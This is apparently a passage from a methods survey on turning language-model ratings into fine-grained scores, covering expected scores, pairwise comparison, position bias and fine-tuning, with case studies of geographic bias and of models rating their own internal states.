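| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Expected scores did better in all eight cases here, and in 92 of 120 when the comparison includes the subsets of RewardBench, a second collection, and prompts that show both answers together. The test measured accuracy on pairs, not ρ, but it gave half a point for a tie, which matches how τ-a treats ties. GPT-4o's rise from 84.0% to 88.0% is therefore equivalent to a rise in τ-a from 0.68 to 0.76.

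Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's greedy scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and its expected scores got 72% of those pairs right. That accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the 4.0-point gain in accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. On untied pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. So the expected scores mostly added detail to the greedy scores' ranking, as we would hope if both measure the same judgement.

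A longer scale did not have this effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scale from 1 to 9 with one from 1 to 99, ties in GPT-4o's greedy scores rose slightly, to 20%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy stayed about the same. The longer scale did not improve the expected scores either. A researcher who has the probabilities can therefore use a short scale, where each score is one token. Gondara and colleagues add that expected scores would make even an accept-or-reject format nearly continuous, since the score would then be the probability of "accept".

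Conde and colleagues used rank correlation to compare models' familiarity ratings for 2,545 English words with two sets of human ratings. Expected scores raised the correlation by up to 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and by about 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B. With its best prompts, GPT-4o-mini reached a ρ of 0.79 with one human set and 0.82 with the other, about the same as the 0.80 between the two sets. Llama remained 0.20 behind.

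An expected score also depends on the model's uncertainty. Suppose two districts are equally dense, but the model has much more information about one than the other. It gives the well-known district a 9 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. It gives the obscure one a 9 with probability 0.5, a 7 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.2. Greedy decoding gives both a 9, while the expected scores are 8.9 and 7.6. The expected scores are reasonable as best guesses, but they rank the obscure district lower because the model has less information about it.

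Wang and colleagues also tested a version that penalizes uncertainty by subtracting more when a low score is likely. It raised accuracy by another 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. This may help in choosing an answer, but the score then combines quality with uncertainty.

Two very different sets of probabilities can also give the same expected score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* therefore evaluates the probabilities themselves as well as the expected score. If the true score is 3.7, the model should give 3 a probability of 0.3 and 4 a probability of 0.7. A model that gave 1 a probability of 0.325 and 5 a probability of 0.675 would also have an expected score of 3.7.

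### When averaging isn't possible or changes little

Some companies do not provide token probabilities, so the method can't be used with their models. Others provide only the highest ones. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, its interface returned the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine scores was missing from the list. The missing scores are improbable, so leaving them out usually changes the average very little.

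Averaging also barely changes the distances between scores when a model is nearly certain of one value, as Llama 3.3 70B was with the campaign advertisements. If a model gives one advertisement an 8 with probability 0.99 and another an 8 with probability 0.98, and otherwise gives a 7, their expected scores are 7.99 and 7.98.

Reasoning before the answer makes a model more certain of its score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, on a scale from 1 to 9, was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. In the table above, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for expected scores but only 1.4 for greedy scores.

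The reason is that the probabilities now depend on the particular explanation the model has just written:

P(score) = Σ P(explanation) × P(score given that explanation)

The sum covers every explanation the model could have written, but a single run gives the score probabilities after only one of them. Suppose a model is equally likely to write an explanation that leads to a 6 and one that leads to an 8. After either explanation, nearly all the probability falls on that one score, so a single run gives an expected score near 6 or near 8, although the average over all explanations is 7. Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of explanation, a short one, and did not average over several explanations. Their result is a reason to check how reasoning affects the scores, but it doesn't prove that reasoning always makes judges worse.

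### Asking several times

Repeated sampling can approximate the average over all explanations without access to token probabilities. The researcher sends the same prompt many times with random sampling on and averages the scores. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimates G-Eval's probabilities from 20 runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unaltered. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) describes the same method with about 100 answers per text, and notes that the weighted average then becomes a plain mean.

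If the model answers without reasoning, averaging repeated answers estimates the same expected score as the token probabilities, but with sampling error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. With GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.8 points, it would be about 0.18 points for 20 answers and 0.08 for 100. Two items whose expected scores differ by 0.1 could easily end up in the wrong order after 20 answers each.

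Repeated sampling helps least with confident models, which produce the most ties. If a model's most likely score has a probability of 0.98, the chance that 20 sampled answers all give that score is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Most such items would still tie, whereas token probabilities would separate them with one request per item.

Le Mens and Gallego also averaged scores, but over different texts. They asked the model where a tweet by a US senator stood on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), with the temperature at 0 and one answer per tweet. They then averaged the scores of a random sample of 100 tweets to get the senator's position. Even if the model uses only multiples of five, an average of 100 scores can be any multiple of 0.05, so ties between senators almost disappear.

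Averaging the scores of a senator's tweets estimates the average position of what the senator writes, which is different from averaging repeated answers to the same question. The errors on single tweets partly cancel out. If they are independent, the typical error in an average over 100 tweets is a tenth of that on a single tweet. Averaging does not remove an error that the model makes on every tweet, such as placing all Republicans too far to the right.

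The errors on single tweets were sizable. GPT-4o scored 557 of a separate set of 899 tweets by members of Congress and judged that the rest had no political content. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the average of about 20 people's ratings, but only 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. For party manifestos, averaging the scores of individual sentences worked better than asking for one score for the whole document. For senators, showing the model the tweets separately or all together made little difference. A single place on a map has no obvious equivalent of the 100 tweets, although a researcher could average over many points to score a district.

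### Choosing between two items

Pairwise comparison replaces the score with a choice. The model sees two texts and says which is, for example, more negative. The Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into one strength, z, per text. The probability that text i wins against text j is

P(i beats j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ).

The probability that one text beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. If text B beats text A in 73% of comparisons and C beats B equally often, the strengths of A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 2, and C should beat A 88% of the time. Real choices never fit perfectly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. A text that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength, so researchers add a small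 penalty on extreme values.

The strengths are not limited to a few values, and the model never has to convert its judgement into a number. However, this method needs more requests. Comparing every pair of 2,000 places takes 1,999,000 comparisons. About 20 comparisons per place may be enough, but that is still 20,000 in total.

Licht and colleagues compared the two methods on the survey answers about immigration, the campaign advertisements and the statements from congressional hearings. Llama and Qwen models either scored each text from 1 to 9, which gave an expected score, or compared texts in pairs, which gave Bradley-Terry strengths. Each prompt contained five examples. This table gives ρ between each method's results and the human reference scores for 100 texts per dataset.

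| Model | Advertisements, pairwise | Advertisements, expected score | Hearings, pairwise | Hearings, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Expected scores did better than pairwise comparison for every model on both datasets. On the survey answers the two methods were about equal, with expected scores ahead by 0.03 for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 8B and level for the two smaller Qwen models. This is surprising because people usually judge more reliably when they compare two texts than when they rate one. The design also favored pairwise comparison, since the reference scores were Bradley-Terry strengths computed from people's choices between pairs, and the models judged the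 same pairs.

That advantage may explain the one measure on which pairwise comparison often did better, since scores from the same statistical model are likely to be spread in a similar way. Its scores were closer to the reference values for the survey answers and the hearings. For Qwen2.5 72B on the survey answers, the typical error was 0.16 with pairwise comparison and 0.20 with expected scores. Pairwise comparison also required far more model calls, because the 334 survey answers formed 6,489 pairs and each pair went to the model in four versions.

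### A study that favours ranking

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, reached the opposite conclusion about texts that express human values such as benevolence. Several language models judged 10,000 texts for each value in two ways: rating each text directly from −10 to 10, and ranking small sets of texts, mostly pairs. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with the Plackett-Luce model, which is identical to Bradley-Terry for pairs and extends it to larger sets. They then rescaled these scores to the same range as the direct ratings.

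| Measure | Direct ratings | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models' scores for a text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The biggest difference from Licht and colleagues' comparison is that *VALUEFLOW* compares ranking with scores taken straight from the model's answer, not with expected scores. Licht and colleagues also found that pairwise comparison beats scores taken straight from the answer, and that expected scores beat both. The two studies are therefore compatible, and *VALUEFLOW* doesn't show whether ranking would have beaten expected scores on its texts.

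Two other features of the design favour ranking. Models can differ in how they use zero on a signed scale, and comparing two texts avoids this problem. The design also stretches every set of ranking scores to the same range, which removes differences in how much of the scale each model uses and could account for part of the fall in variance from 12.6 to 2.1. A researcher could remove the same differences from direct ratings by converting them to ranks. The last row is better evidence for ranking, because stretching a scale can't change the order of two texts, though tied ratings may explain some of that gap.

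Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the better method also depends on how strong the judge is. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it chose directly between two answers without an explanation, compared with 88.0% when using its expected scores. Llama 3.1 8B was much less accurate when choosing directly, at 68.6% compared with 79.3% for expected scores. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, which probably makes them easier to compare than two unrelated survey answers.

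### Preferring the first or the last

A choice between two items adds an error that separate scores can't have, because the model may favour a position. Gondara and colleagues measured this in the format that compares each answer with a fixed one. The judge's verdict ranged from +2, if the answer shown first was much better, to −2, if the second was. For 500 answers per judge they asked again with the order reversed. If q is the preference for the answer and b the preference for the first position, then

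verdict in the original order = q + b

verdict in the reversed order = −q + b.

Half the sum of the two verdicts is b, the effect of position, and half the difference is q, the preference between the answers. If a judge calls an answer slightly better when it comes first (+1) and calls a tie when it comes second (0), q and b are both 0.5, so position affects the verdicts as much as the answers do. The average b was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first. When the judges compared 4,000 answers with identical copies, Qwen called a tie 99.6% of the time, DeepSeek 95.8% and Nemotron only 42.3%.

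This helps to explain why the tournament's correlations were so low. It showed each pair once, in list order, so the first answer on the list always appeared first in its pairs and the last always appeared second. Among prompts with four answers, Nemotron selected the first on the list 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek selected the last 44.6% of the time. Without a position bias, each figure should have been about 25%. The tournament's scores had few ties, but much of their extra detail reflected the order of the list.

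Asking in both orders and averaging removes a constant preference for one position. Licht and colleagues reversed the order of the texts and also swapped their labels, which made four versions of each pair. In one of their examples, the model's probability of choosing a given text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four versions, averaging 0.688. Averaging the probabilities before turning them into a choice works better than making a choice in each order and then combining the choices. When Llama 3.1 8B could call one answer better or declare a tie, averaging first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. A large preference in one order could then outweigh a small one in the other, instead of producing a tie.

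Even after this correction, a pairwise choice is a new judgement. Models' choices between two items often contradict the values they give each item directly, as Lehmann and colleagues found with rivers and cities. A better ρ from pairs therefore does not show that the original scores contained the same ranking.

### Examples in the prompt

A few scored examples in the prompt show the model how to use the scale. Without them, a model may, for instance, rate every word between 2 and 4. For word familiarity, Conde and colleagues gave "imam" as a 2, "theology" as a 4 and "fridge" as a 7. The prompt with these examples was their best on both sets of human ratings considered together.

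In Licht and colleagues' data, five random examples raised the ρ of Qwen2.5 7B's expected scores on the survey answers from 0.63 to 0.81, and that of Qwen2.5 32B's from 0.71 to 0.85. If examples only changed how a model spreads its scores over the scale, they could raise ρ for greedy scores by reducing ties, but they would hardly affect it for expected scores. The examples must therefore also have changed the order of the texts, by bringing how the models interpreted "fear of immigration" closer to the view of the people who supplied the reference scores. The gains were smaller for advertisements, at 0.01 to 0.08 for the four models other than Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing examples to illustrate particular points on the scale was not consistently better than picking them at random.

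This is useful for predicting human ratings, but less so for finding out what a model already associates with a concept or a place, because the scores then partly reflect the examples.

### Training on human labels

Fine-tuning goes further in the same direction. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model far smaller than the largest ones they prompted, on pairs of texts that people had compared. The model outputs a number r for each text, and training reduces

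loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r_high − r_low)) ),

where r_high belongs to the text that people chose and r_low to the other. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the human choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two outputs are equal and falls to 0.13 when the chosen text is ahead by 2. After training, the model scores one text at a time and needs no more pairs. Its output is a decimal number instead of a written score, so ties are rare.

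| Training data | Fear of immigration | Negativity of advertisements | Grandstanding in hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All available pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Best prompted model, no training | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Training on 500 pairs was enough to beat the best prompted model on grandstanding. On fear of immigration it took 2,000 pairs, and on advertisements the prompted model stayed slightly ahead. Training on human scores for single texts needed more data than training on pairs.

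Psychologists have found similar numbers useful for word ratings. Conde and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised ρ on word familiarity from 0.8 to 0.9. After training on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which Spanish speakers learn a word, a model's ratings matched people's as closely as people's match each other's, and more ratings added little. The improvement was small for the same question in English, perhaps because models already handle English well or because the published ratings were in their training data. A model trained on English familiarity ratings gave gradually worse results in Spanish, German and Dutch.

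Fine-tuning alone does not eliminate clustering. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 2,000 ratings with decimals, its estimates of the age at which English speakers learn a word still tended to be whole numbers, even though the prompt allowed decimals. Conde and colleagues add that expected scores do not always work with a fine-tuned model.

A fine-tuned model's ρ measures how well the model can learn to predict the labels, including the labellers' habits and mistakes, not how finely the original model distinguished the items. The same caution applies to Buckmann and colleagues' linear model on hidden states. Training is a good choice for someone who needs scores for a million speeches and has 2,000 labelled pairs, but Manvi and colleagues could not have used it to find out what information about population density GPT-4 Turbo already contained.

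## What does the correlation show when there are no true values?

For population density, a high ρ means that a model's scores are accurate. Nobody has measured how moral the residents of each town are, and on that topic Manvi and colleagues treated a high ρ as a fault. They asked their five models to rate the residents of the same 2,000 places for likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic, again from 0.0 to 9.9. They then correlated the ratings with infant survival, the reverse of infant mortality, as a stand-in for living conditions. With greedy decoding, they obtained these values of ρ:

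| Topic | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Attractiveness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Intelligence | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Work ethic | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All 25 correlations are positive. The places with the lowest average ranks are mainly in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. Those with the highest are mainly in North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia.

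### From a correlation to a bias

The argument has three premises:

1. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse to answer.
2. None of these responses would produce a correlation with living conditions.
3. The models' ratings do correlate with living conditions.

Manvi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against places with worse living conditions.

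The claim that an unbiased model would not distinguish between places is partly a rule about how models should behave. A model could rate intelligence by years of schooling, which statisticians measure and which vary with living conditions. Its ratings would contain some information, though not about the quality in the question, and a low rating would still insult people who had little chance to go to school. It is harder to think of such a measure for morality. Random ratings are also an odd ideal, because some towns would get low morality ratings for no reason.

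Another objection is that the prompt pushes models to differentiate between places. It requires a number relative to all other places, so the ratings may not reflect what a model would say in normal use. Manvi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3.5 more ordinary questions on the ChatGPT website. When it had to choose between Africa and Europe, it chose Africa all 30 times as a place to see wildlife, see deserts or go on a safari, and Europe all 50 times as a place to meet likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people.

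GPT-3.5 also answered five open questions, such as where to find warm and empathetic neighbours. The countries it recommended had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those it left out. This second result is weaker evidence, because three of the five questions were about where to live, and healthy countries are a sensible answer whatever their residents are like.

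Random ratings would rarely produce correlations as large as most of those in the table. For 2,000 independent places, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If neighbouring places get such similar ratings that the sample is equivalent to only about 300 independent places, the standard deviation rises to 0.06. Chance could then explain GPT-4 Turbo's 0.10 on morality, but not Gemini Pro's 0.63.

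A model whose ratings have a correlation near zero with infant survival could still be unfair, for example by favouring cities or the followers of one religion. Manvi and colleagues also tried population density, night-time light and built-up land, but infant survival had the strongest correlations. Infant survival goes together with wealth, schooling and probably the amount of English-language text about a place, so the correlation shows whose residents get lower ratings but doesn't show why.

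### An order in the decimals

GPT-4 Turbo looks fairly unbiased on three of the five topics under greedy decoding, but not with expected scores, which average over the probabilities of the first digit. "Spread" is again the average distance of the greedy scores from their mean.

| Topic | Spread | Greedy ρ | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Attractiveness | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
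| Morality | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Work ethic | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

If about 99% of places had the same greedy score for morality, ties alone would explain the difference between 0.55 and 0.10. The expected scores for morality also had a spread of only 0.12 points, so averaging revealed an order without making the ratings much more varied. According to Manvi and colleagues, expected scores can vary meaningfully down to the fourth decimal place.

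ρ doesn't show whether such an order matters, because it doesn't measure the size of differences. The bias is negligible for someone who reads the printed answers, since they see almost the same number for every town.

A small difference in expected scores matters more when software uses it to make decisions. A program that lists the ten towns with the highest expected scores picks the same ten whether they lead by a whole point or by 0.0001. Random sampling also reveals small preferences. Suppose a model rates one town 6 in 3% of its answers and another town 6 in 1%, and otherwise answers 5. The expected scores differ by 0.02, but over 100,000 requests about each town, the first gets about 2,000 more sixes.

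Some of the order may come from the model's uncertainty rather than the places' poverty, because expected scores can also be lower for places that a model has little information about. Comparing famous and obscure towns within one rich country would help separate the two explanations. If the obscure towns also score lower, uncertainty probably plays a part.

### A score that includes size

Manvi and colleagues wanted a measure that counts large differences more heavily than tiny ones. Their bias score is

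B = ρ × MAD × a²,

where ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the spread of the ratings and a is the share of requests that the model answered. For morality, the two most different models are Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo:

- Gemini Pro: 0.63 × 1.23 × 1.00² = 0.77
- GPT-4 Turbo: 0.10 × 0.12 × 0.98² = 0.01

With expected scores, GPT-4 Turbo's B would rise to 0.06, still less than a tenth of Gemini Pro's. Averaged over the five topics, B was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2.

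Because B is a product, one small factor can make it small even when the others are large. A model that picked every rating at random between 0.0 and 9.9 would have a spread of about 2.5, which Manvi and colleagues consider inappropriate on sensitive topics. But its ρ would be around 0.02 in absolute value, so B would be at most about 0.05 and the model would appear less biased than GPT-4 Turbo.

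The spread factor rewards models that use little of the scale, whatever the reason. On work ethic, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo both have a B of 0.23, but GPT-4 Turbo evidently narrowed its ratings for this topic and Llama 2 hardly did. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a spread of 0.49, about a quarter of its average on the six topics with ground truth. Llama 2's had a spread of 0.70, about four fifths of its own average.

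B also depends on the scale's units. If the scale ran from 0 to 99 instead of 0.0 to 9.9, every rating, the spread and B would be ten times as large. Dividing the spread by its maximum, 4.95 on the 0.0 to 9.9 scale, would remove this effect.

Multiplying by the squared answer rate gives a model a lower, and so better, B when it refuses more often. Mixtral answered only 67% of the questions about intelligence, which cut its B from 0.42 to 0.19. This adjustment makes sense if the model refuses equally often for all places. If it refused only for rich places, or only for poor ones, the refusals would themselves be unequal treatment, but B would still fall.

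If a model rates poorer places higher, ρ and B are negative. On a list where lower means less biased, a model with a B of −0.5 would rank ahead of one with a B of 0. Averaging over topics causes a similar problem, since 0.5 on morality and −0.5 on likability average to 0. Researchers should therefore compare distances from zero. No B in the 2024 results was negative, so the problem did not arise there.

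### The score in 2026

Wongso and colleagues reused the score in November 2026 for decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. They correlated the ratings with infant mortality instead of survival, which reverses the sign, so a negative B now means lower ratings for places with worse living conditions. These are their results with the complete description of each place, with Gemini Pro's 2024 values converted to the same sign:

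| Model | Likability | Attractiveness | Morality | Intelligence | Work ethic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (2024) | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.77 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| KnowLine-31B-Gen1 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.84 | −0.79 |
| Sieve-31B-v3 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| Jev-1.14 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
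| GLiDE-27B | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

B was negative for all six new models on all five topics, even when they received only the coordinates or only the address. On intelligence, three of the new models were more biased than Gemini Pro, the most biased model of 2024. The 2026 values use expected scores and the 2024 values use greedy scores, but this probably makes little difference here. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on intelligence, using expected scores would have changed the size of B only from 0.33 to 0.39.

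Most of the bias seems to come from the general language models that developers used to build the decision models, but further training sometimes added to it. For example, the base model Gemma 4 31B had a B of 0.01 on attractiveness, while KnowLine and Sieve, which build on it, both had −0.33.

GPT-6 Luna's values are near zero on three topics because it rated almost every place about 5.0, but its ranking was still biased. In a test on 500 places, its intelligence ratings correlated with infant mortality at −0.62 when given only the address. Wongso and colleagues therefore advise reading B together with ρ.

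That test also reworded the prompt, which shows how much B depends on wording. Jev answered every question about intelligence, so its B is simply ρ times the spread. With addresses only, and all ratings converted to the scale from 0.0 to 9.9, the published figures give these values:

| Prompt | ρ | Spread | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.90 | 0.70 | −0.63 |
| Different introduction | −0.89 | 0.74 | −0.66 |
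| Topic in other words | −0.83 | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.86 | 0.95 | −0.82 |
| Reversed scale (0.0 is highest) | −0.87 | 0.33 | −0.29 |

ρ hardly changes, but B varies almost threefold. Refusals can have a similar effect. When GPT-6 Luna received only coordinates, reversing the scale raised its refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%. Its ρ stayed almost the same, at −0.48 and −0.49, but B shrank from −0.04 to −0.01. A comparison of two models' B values is therefore meaningful only if both had the same prompt, and even then a small difference could come from how each model responds to the wording.

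### Choosing between places

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked for choices instead of ratings. Between March and May 2025, the three geographers, from Oxford and the University of Kentucky, sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The questions compared countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods on 311 qualities. A typical question was whether Germany or Brazil is safer, and the model had to answer with one name.

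They asked about each pair in both orders, which took 38,612 questions per quality for 197 countries. A country gained a point when the model chose it both times, lost one when the model chose the other country both times, and neither gained nor lost a point when the answers conflicted or the model refused. Scores could range from −196 to 196.

When ChatGPT was asked where people are smarter, every high-income country ended up in the top group. Nearly all African countries were in the middle or below, and Chad came last. According to the University of Kentucky, ChatGPT tended to favor higher-income regions on both very subjective questions and seemingly more objective ones.

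Kerche and colleagues use subjective questions to reveal associations that the model has picked up from its training text, and they reject the expectation that the answers should be random. Their method makes the model choose between two countries, so it can't rate them equally and can stay neutral only by contradicting itself or refusing to answer. About 16% of country comparisons ended in a contradiction or refusal. These outcomes were most common for qualities such as stupidity and ugliness, and least common for safety or political stability.

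Like ρ, these rankings don't reflect how strong a preference is. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the model choose its more probable answer much more often. If the model originally gave one country a probability of 60% and the other 40%, it would now choose the first 98% of the time, so a slight preference would produce nearly the same ranking as a strong one.

Kerche and colleagues left comparisons with other statistics to later work, so the study gives no figure to compare with the correlations with infant survival. They read the pattern from maps and sorted it into five types of bias, such as a preference for well-documented places. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presents these types as helping to explain why rich regions do well. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Some results also don't fit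 a simple preference for wealth, since Iran came first for poetry traditions and Nigeria ranked high for music. The full rankings are public, so anyone could correlate all the country rankings with infant survival to see how common the pattern is.

### Models' ratings of themselves

Researchers also lack true values when a model rates its own state, such as how interested it is in a conversation. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) uses the model's hidden states in place of true values. To measure wellbeing, Martorell had small open models answer questions as a happy assistant and as a sad one, then computed the direction in which the two sets of hidden states differed. A hidden state's position along that direction is its "probe score" for wellbeing. Martorell built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

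During ordinary conversations on subjects such as meal planning, Martorell asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. Martorell kept the question and the rating out of the conversation, so they could not affect later turns. Here a high correlation would suggest that the ratings reflect something inside the model.

The first version of the study found that expected scores in Llama 3.2 3B correlated with the probe scores from before the question, at 0.40 for focus and up to 0.76 for interest. Greedy ratings were nearly useless because they took an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 different values per state.

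The current version, with eight models and 100 conversations for each, reached a different conclusion. It removed changes that happen over the course of a conversation and measured how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one. These are averages over the eight models:

| State | Probe score before the question | Probe score as the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
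| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The ratings therefore followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. The question itself lowered the probe score for interest by 5.3 standard deviations, compared with the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response lowered it by 5.2, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing rose by 0.70 points while the probe score before the question fell by 0.63 standard deviations, so someone using the ratings to monitor the conversation would have missed that fall.

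The first version found stronger correlations even within single turns, so shared changes over time can't fully explain the difference between versions. The current version used more models and built its probes differently, which may account for some of it. Expected scores still correlated more strongly than greedy scores with the probe score after the question, at 0.44 versus 0.35 for wellbeing and 0.39 versus 0.28 for interest.

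The probes may partly explain the weak results. They come from texts written in a happy or a sad tone, so they may measure tone more than any lasting state. As a check, Martorell shifted the hidden states along each probe's direction and asked another model which of two responses sounded, for example, happier. That model picked the intended response in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state tested. This shows that shifts along the probes' directions affect how a response sounds, but not that the probes capture everything a rating could reflect. A low correlation could mean that the ratings are wrong, that the probes are wrong, or that the two measure different things.
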